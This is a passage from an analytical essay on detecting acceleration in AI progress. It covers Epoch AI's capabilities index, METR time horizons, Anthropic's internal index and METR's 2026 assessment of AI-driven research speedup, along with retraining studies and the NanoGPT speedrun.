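Uncertainty about the date of the acceleration widens the range further. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date, the lag to the December finding is 16 to 33 months.

### When the evidence was there

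Some of this delay came from the analysis, because the ECI didn't exist until late 2025. Later scores can be used to reconstruct roughly what someone tracking progress with such an index could have seen. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models, based on 13 records, and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, based on 10.

By the time OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, all ten non-reasoning records and the first four reasoning records were out. A line through the non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year, and a line through the four reasoning records rises by 15.6. If the noise is 2.0 points, the slopes differ by about 2.1 standard errors, which is enough to pass a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate.

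That is seven months after the first reasoning models. With these inputs, the lag formula gives about ten months for 80% power if a jump is possible, so the timing roughly matches the formula. Nobody published a formal finding for another eight months. The monitor in this reconstruction does benefit from hindsight, because its scores come from a later version of the index and it is already set up to separate reasoning models from the rest.

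The result also depends heavily on GPT-4. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points over the following year, even among non-reasoning models. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning slope is 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Excluding GPT-4 also reduces the April 2025 difference to about one standard error, and the speedup factor in the September 2026 data from 2.2 to 1.3.

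GPT-4 was a real frontier model, so there's no good reason to leave it out. But its large effect, like the April 2024 bend, suggests that part of the acceleration began before reasoning models. It's also possible that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, which would have made the next year look slow.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI's April 2026 report is the most thorough public test. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML. The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks, including competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath.

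Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened gradually: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

Epoch AI compared them using expanding-window cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts later models from a growing set of earlier ones. The first cutoff for the ECI was June 2024, before any reasoning models. Epoch AI chose in advance to use prediction error over six months as its main measure. It also checked the error for the next release alone and over periods of 3, 9 and 12 months.

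It also analyzed four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the record day by day, one holding it flat between releases and the other drawing a straight line from one release to the next. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate lines predicted best across those three. A single straight line predicted best for WeirdML, but WeirdML's record is short, so this is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

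The study gives better evidence that a break happened than of how soon a monitor could have found it. Epoch AI split the models into reasoning and non-reasoning in hindsight, and a monitor in late 2024 would not have known that this was the right split.

### A jump, a bend or a curve

The September 2026 lines differ in both level and slope. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and the line for non-reasoning models at 132.6. This one-time jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, while the steeper slope of the reasoning line adds nearly 8 points to the gap every year.

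Six months later, the jump still makes up more than half of the gap between the lines. If the old line continues unchanged, the gap is about 18 points by June 2026, and the jump makes up only a quarter of it.

Epoch AI couldn't determine the new growth rate because several of the gradually steepening curves also predicted well. The differences between them are too small to see in four years of data. For example, if a line bends halfway through that period from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, the closest quadratic curve stays within about 1.3 points of it, which is less than the noise in a typical model's score. But if both continue for two more years, the quadratic ends up 14 points higher, about a year's progress at the new rate.

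According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier advanced linearly from September 2024 to June 2026, with no sign of a second change in slope. However, Anthropic has reported a separate change in trend in its own models in late 2025.

### Has progress already passed its fastest point?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the data since 2024 fit the steep middle of an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) at least as plausibly as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

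They also propose a model in which a system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that multiplying several sigmoids with staggered start dates gives nearly exponential growth until the last one levels off. If they are right, fast progress needs regular breakthroughs as large as reasoning models. They present this as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have ruled out continued exponential growth.

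METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* replies that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data can therefore lead to very different estimates of the sigmoid's ceiling.

Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid to horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes adds nine times as much to the squared error as a 100% error on GPT-4's horizon of five minutes. The last few models therefore largely determine the sigmoid's shape.

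Results since then count against the single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and frontier horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be around 200 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 289 minutes, though with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Its interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even the lower end was about two and a half times the ceiling.

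The two-component model leaves more room for growth. Its projection stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026, which implies a horizon of about five hours in June. Reasoning would then be at half its ceiling, so the horizon could not rise much beyond 10 or 11 hours. Mythos Preview's estimated horizon is also above that limit, although the lower end of its interval is not.

The faster trend, with horizons doubling every 89 days, was more accurate. Extended from Opus 4.5's revised figure of 320 minutes, it gives a horizon of about 15 hours by early April 2026. The match is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

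### Does "faster" depend on the scale?

A more basic objection is that ability has no natural unit. Measured in minutes, the horizon rose from 114 for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 289 for Opus 4.5 in November, a larger increase than in all the years before. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.3 doublings, which is fast but not extraordinary. Neither scale is obviously the right one for ability, and whether a trend bends can depend on the scale used.

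One critic also argues that the ECI and METR's time horizons may show an acceleration at the same time because they share a flaw. Some tests separate models more sharply than others, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score on those tests. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and in the ECI's data they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. If the ECI doesn't correct for this properly, steady progress could look like an acceleration.

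METR's task set could produce the same illusion. It combines very short tasks, some taking people only seconds, with tasks that take from a minute to many hours. Scores begin to rise faster around when models have mastered the short tasks. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models, steady progress would appear to speed up at that point.

In METR's early results, with the short tasks excluded, horizons doubled about every six months for models released from 2023 to early 2025, and about every three months for models from 2024 alone. The acceleration therefore doesn't depend entirely on the change from short tasks to long ones, but this evidence is also weak because METR had only two models from 2023.

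The objection about units applies much less to algorithmic progress. Stretching or squeezing the ability scale doesn't change which models have reached a given level or how much compute they used to reach it. The measured rate of progress still depends on which tests define that level, but not on whether one step in ability is as large as another.

### Gains in mathematics and programming

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures focus on mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted. Software can check answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its successes. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

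The commenter on o3 made a similar prediction in April 2025, expecting horizons to double every three to four months on well-defined tasks and every seven months on more realistic work. METR found doubling times of two to six months on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks. The fast trend therefore extends beyond METR's own tasks, but these tests also have answers that are easy to check.

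There is some evidence against a sharp divide. METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. But no task had more than eight of the features, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

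How much this matters depends on what the monitor wants to detect. Faster progress in programming alone could speed up AI research, because that research involves a lot of programming. A threshold like Anthropic's refers to aggregate capabilities, so it requires evidence from a wider range of work.

### What the break shows about algorithmic progress

Growth in total training compute can't explain the acceleration. If ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points, gaining an extra 8 points a year would require training compute to grow about 35-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26. That is growth of about fourfold a year, and GPT-5 used much less compute than Grok 4.

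Companies changed how they used their compute. According to Epoch AI, heavier use of reinforcement learning, more compute for running models, and the first models to write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. A trend line can't separate the effects of changes that came so close together.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pre-training. For its compute estimates, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took about 10% as much compute as pre-training for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4. Going from 10% to 100% multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by ten but total training compute by only 1.8, so anyone who tracks only the total will credit most of the gain to better algorithms. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, so companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning with so little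 effect on total compute.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. The ECI scores of leading reasoning models generally come from settings that let them think for a long time. If thinking for longer raises a model's score, the model needs less training compute to reach a given score. This counts as algorithmic progress even though each answer uses more compute.

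By the usual definition, algorithmic progress probably sped up in 2024, at least on tasks with answers that are easy to check. But companies could have achieved this by rapidly scaling up one new training method, without researchers finding new ideas any faster, so the speedup is not evidence that AI had begun to accelerate research. To work out how much of the speedup came from better methods, an outside monitor would need separate compute figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and running the models.

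## The acceleration reported at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The AI models of 2024 contributed little to the research behind their successors. By late 2025, Anthropic's researchers were leaving much of their programming to AI, and the company's models seem to have improved faster from about October of that year. Anthropic and METR published several estimates of this second acceleration over the following year, so readers can follow how the evidence changed as new models came out.

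Most of these estimates use the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It adds the company's own benchmarks and unreleased models, so its scores are not comparable with those of the public index.

### One model above the line

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The model's system card, the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model, included a chart of AECI scores over time. Anthropic's earlier models lay close to a straight line and Mythos Preview lay well above it. Anthropic chose a breakpoint, fitted one line before it and another after it, and divided the second slope by the first. It did this for two breakpoints:

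| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The old slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the new slopes, which depend on a single model. Anthropic later gave the figures needed to check this. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line.

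Suppose that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both lay exactly on that line. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the new slope depends on three models released over 19 weeks, and the best line through them rises by 28.9 points a year, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, only two models are left, released 61 days apart. An extra 5.8 points in two months is an extra 35 points a year, for a total of about 48. Anthropic's figure is higher, at 67.4, but dating Mythos Preview only three weeks earlier would close the gap, as would lowering Opus 4.6's score by only three points.

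The ratio also depends on the choice of old slope. Dividing 28.8 by 15.5 gives 1.86, below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but dividing it by 13.6 gives 2.1, above the threshold.

How unusual Mythos Preview was depends on the noise in the scores. Predicting a ninth model from eight evenly spaced ones gives an error of about 1.3 times the noise in a single model. With noise of 1.2 points, as in recent public ECI records, Mythos Preview was almost four standard errors above the line. With the more cautious estimate of 2.5 points, it was 1.8 standard errors above, which only just passes a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. In both cases, a one-off jump would explain the result just as well as a steeper slope would.

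Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the old line. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. With the same assumptions as before and an old slope of 13.6, including it lowers the ratio from 2.1 to 1.7 for the Opus 4.5 breakpoint and from 3.6 to 2.2 for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint.

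Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of model, larger than the Opus models. If so, part of its lead came from its size, and Opus 4.7 was better evidence of whether Anthropic's methods were improving faster. But Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether using that model had sped up the company's research.

### What observers concluded in the spring

Anthropic said that AI had not caused the jump. Its statement, quoted in the Forecasting AI Futures blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, credited the gains the company could identify to human research. In interviews, the people involved told Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive.

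The post's title comes from the higher of the two ratios, since two months at 4.3 times the old pace is about 8.6 months of progress. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gave a smaller gain of about 8 points, or six months of progress. The post concluded that the jump was probably an outlier, but that progress would probably stay faster than before. It also said Anthropic may have optimised its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would inflate the AECI.

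Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, was similarly cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He thought an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. One of his examples shows that a combined trend can accelerate even when its components don't. The total revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so even if those rates had stayed constant, total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

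People also tried to infer the pace of progress from how much AI helped Anthropic's staff. In an informal poll on the company's Slack, 130 employees reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all the staff work four times as fast. He estimated that a true fourfold speedup of labour would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, whereas Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

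### The August risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover whether AI is speeding up the company's research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

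By July, one METR researcher thought AI was already helping a great deal. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, progress might not have doubled, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

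The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in private, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

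METR saw the private version and published its response, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody could measure the factor precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

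The August factor and the AECI ratio also measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the August factor compares research with AI to the same research without it. The AECI ratio, like Anthropic's threshold, compares current progress with past progress.

### METR's November assessment

METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked on the assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not have unrestricted access to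 Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The main result is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny gives the ranges around it:

| Estimate | Speedup factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, across different analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
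| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The confidence interval makes steady progress look very unlikely, but it reflects only the scatter of the models around one chosen pair of lines. Other defensible choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which is almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to broader abilities. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so they no longer separate the best models well. AP (2026) left out most of this uncertainty when it summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

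METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 2024 acceleration could also explain it. If other companies' models were already on a faster trend before October 2025, including them makes the old slope steeper and the ratio smaller.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the AECI did. For an overall speedup of *R* instead of a doubling, the earlier formula for the algorithmic speedup becomes:

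1 + (*R* − 1)/*s*

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that *s*, the share of progress due to algorithms, is about 0.54. If that share holds for Anthropic, an overall speedup of 1.9 means that algorithmic progress became about 2.7 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 4.3. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the share, because the company redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, among other figures.

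### How much of it was due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. One reading is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, the extra is 0.9 and AI's part is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this reading, the total acceleration could reach a factor of 2 well before the speedup from AI alone did.

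METR thought that other factors probably played a larger role than AI when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that two of the eleven employees METR quoted mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another employee preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

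Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and list what was missing. The list includes the estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it, so seeing it might not settle the question.

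Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The result also surprised METR's team, which is some reassurance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

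### A jump, a steeper slope or both

The unreleased models in METR's data greatly strengthen the case for a steeper slope. Mowshowitz points out that with only Anthropic's public models, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview with the same slope before and after. The later unreleased models are too far above that line for a single jump to explain them.

But the slope could have changed as well as the level, in which case the speedup would be smaller than 1.9. dprkay used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Using a new model to speed up research takes time, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave 1.69. Both are informal fits to a published chart, without confidence intervals.

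Comparing models of a similar size gives a less stable answer. In dprkay's version, recent Opus models improve by about 35 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29. Both rates can't continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have trained the newer Opus models on Mythos output, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. dprkay tentatively concluded that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and doubled only recently, but that the whole pattern might be noise.

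### Did reasoning models arrive late at Anthropic?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a comment on METR's assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. When each company's best models are plotted separately, the 2024 acceleration is mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

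On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI doing the research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to do it. Anthropic could have sped up about a year later from the same one-off change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If AI assistance had caused a second speedup, nostalgebraist would expect the leading models to be improving at four times their original pace by now, and they aren't.

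The objection is strong, because a delayed change in training methods would produce much the same chart. The timing is some evidence against it, since Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. But the company may not have used reinforcement learning on a large scale until later.

METR's compute data should help to separate the two explanations. As in 2024, growth in reinforcement learning might barely show in total training compute, so the total alone would not rule it out. But according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR separate compute figures for each area of training, along with measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR could therefore look for such growth, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check this themselves because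 METR published no figures for the individual stages.

Both explanations can be partly true. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased research labour, but thinks some of the speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start.

A better test is to look for a second speedup at companies that already had one from reasoning models. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents, so OpenAI's trend should steepen again if AI assistance is the cause, but not if nostalgebraist is right.

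### What the public index showed by November

The public ECI showed no sign of a second acceleration up to July 2026. A company can speed up without affecting this series while its models trail the leader's. For example, a company that starts five points behind and improves by 28 points a year, while the frontier improves by 14, takes more than four months to catch up and sets no records until then.

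Epoch AI reported in its brief of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a record of 174 points on the public index, ahead of the earlier trend. The line that Epoch AI fitted in September reaches between 167 and 168 points by that date, so the model was about six points above it. Mythos Preview was in almost the same position on the AECI in April. In both cases, a single model was well above an established line, and it was too early to say whether the slope had changed.

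By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below the record of 162.5, so OpenAI's best score rose by at least 11 points in about four months. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, that would have taken about ten months. The explanation from nostalgebraist does not predict a second speedup like this, but the rise could still be a one-off jump.

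### How long detection took

METR's assessment came out about 13 months after the estimated breakpoint. Anthropic published several estimates in the meantime, and Mowshowitz lists the later ones:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Months since October 2025 | Speedup in the AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card | 6 | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | 12 | At least 1.5 |
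| By early November 2026 | Claude Haiku system card | Up to 13 | About 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR, with unreleased models | 13 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

The lower ratio from April, 1.86, turned out to be almost the same as METR's. The new slopes also match, at 28.8 points a year in April and about 29 on METR's chart. But nobody could have known in April that 1.86 was a better estimate than 4.3, or that Mythos Preview was not just an outlier. Data from the next seven months barely changed the best estimate but made it much more credible.

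Thirteen months is close to the 12 months calculated earlier for detecting a doubling on the ECI with realistic corrections and noise of 2.5 points. METR's investigation took up about eleven weeks of that time. METR could also use unreleased models, which give more data points and appear earlier than public ones. Someone with only the public models would still have had trouble ruling out a one-off jump in November.

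If the pace was 1.9 times the old rate throughout the delay, Anthropic made almost 12 months of additional progress, measured at the old rate, before METR published.

This evidence was enough to detect an acceleration, but not to tell whether it had reached a factor of 2. Treating METR's interval as roughly normal on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the true factor is at least 2. That figure accounts for statistical error but not for uncertainty about the choice of method.

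Waiting longer may not help much, because the old slope will always be uncertain. Suppose Anthropic released eight frontier models between March 2024 and October 2025, and the noise was 2.5 points. The standard error of the old slope would then be about 11%. A true speedup of 2.2 would be only 10% above the threshold, so the difference would be less than one standard error however many new models came out.

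Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued from the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the company had already crossed it.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic could therefore act before the statistical evidence was conclusive. But outside monitors can't check a decision based on expected progress without the company's forecasts, which are among the details Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

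## Retraining experiments as a direct measure of the rate

Retraining experiments can separate how much of an acceleration came from algorithms and how much from compute, which is hard to tell from trend lines. A researcher trains one model with old methods and another with new ones until both reach the same score, then compares the compute each run used. The researcher chooses the compute, so it doesn't rise over time as it does in regression data. Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance.

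### Image classifiers and language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to train later image classifiers to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, on ImageNet. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months, a rate of 0.23 powers of ten a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a doubling time of about 9 months from a regression, but 16 months is well inside their interval.

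Retraining has its own sources of error. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a model adjusts during training, the measured efficiency of many designs rose 2- to 4-fold, with little effect on final accuracy. At the rate they measured, that increase equals 1.3 to 2.7 years of progress. Repeating the runs doesn't remove an error like this, because every repeat uses the same schedule.

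Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models. In ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time), most innovations saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. The individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the main language model design before the transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

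They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of prediction error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the training compute of 2023, they estimated a 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations together. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% came from a better split of compute between model size and training data.

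The extrapolation is the weak point of this estimate. Even with the curves still matching the measured results at 10^16 operations, the total would be 485-fold if the difference between the two designs' scaling slopes were a quarter smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were a quarter larger. Epoch AI objected that the experiments stop about five powers of ten short of the scale the results are meant to describe, and leave out gains from better data and later stages of training.

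In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested data as well. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better recipes cut the compute needed 3.7-fold and better data cut it 12-fold.

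Multiplying those gains together gives 44-fold. But Patel and Han also compared the newest recipe and data directly with the oldest, and found a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That doesn't mean the compute savings multiply, and the gap between 44-fold and 15-fold suggests that the savings overlap by a factor of about three.

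### The NanoGPT speedrun

These studies measure progress about once a year at best, while the public contest *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) measures it far more often. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change almost anything except the data. An entry that changes the training method must include enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that it reaches the target.

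METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The contest measures time, but *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a LessWrong post from Gundlach's team, estimates that nearly all the improvement came from using fewer operations. Other changes, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

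The pace has changed several times. The next table uses the dated records in *Modded-NanoGPT* up to October 2025, METR's figure for March 2026, and the 81.2 seconds that *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported in May.

| Period | Record, in minutes | Fall in training time, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 24.9 to 2.93 | About 950-fold |
| January to July 2025 | 3.01 to 2.82 | 1.15-fold |
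| July to October 2025 | 2.82 to 2.35 | 2-fold |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 3- to 4-fold |
| March to May 2026 | 1.43 to 1.35 | About 1.3-fold |

The second row starts higher than the first one ends because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software. These changes alone added 2.8% to the record, equal to about 40% of the progress made over the following six months.

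The burst in late 2024 came mostly from applying or adapting known methods. METR found that only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the contest, an optimizer called Muon. Over the contest's whole history, such ideas contributed a 1.6-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year, to the total gain of 31-fold.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2, which the contest's baseline copies, because so much of the gain came from older research. That gives about 1.6-fold a year, almost the same as Patel and Han's 1.57. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contest holds the data fixed and most of Patel and Han's gain came from data. With fixed data, their rate was 1.24-fold a year.

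Training costs provide a rougher check. According to a January post quoted by Willison (2026), the cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly 10-fold of that, which leaves 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.

### Did AI agents change the trend?

The clearest upward bend came in the summer of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that had stayed near three minutes since January and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. But the bend is weak evidence about the pace of AI research in general, because a single enthusiast with spare time can bend this trend. One contributor set nine of the 17 records between 13 July and 24 October, and those nine supplied nearly 60% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

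AI agents contributed little to this speedup. The official history credits them, each with a human partner, with four of the 77 records up to March 2026. The first came on 11 September 2025, after the pace had picked up, and cut training time by 1.2%. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but noted that recent human entries were similar. The credits could also miss AI help where contributors used a coding assistant without saying so.

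Agents have since become better at this kind of work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for two weeks on a separate track that counts training steps instead of time. They cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* later started 18 AI models from a baseline of 3,290 steps, without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in under nine days, compared with a claimed human record of 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

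The company Recursive reported that its AI system had cut the main-track time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site. That 2.8% saving is more than twice the average saving for records set between May and October 2025. A few more entries like this would steepen the trend, but the change would partly reflect how much computing time companies chose to use on a contest.

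### How short the lag could become

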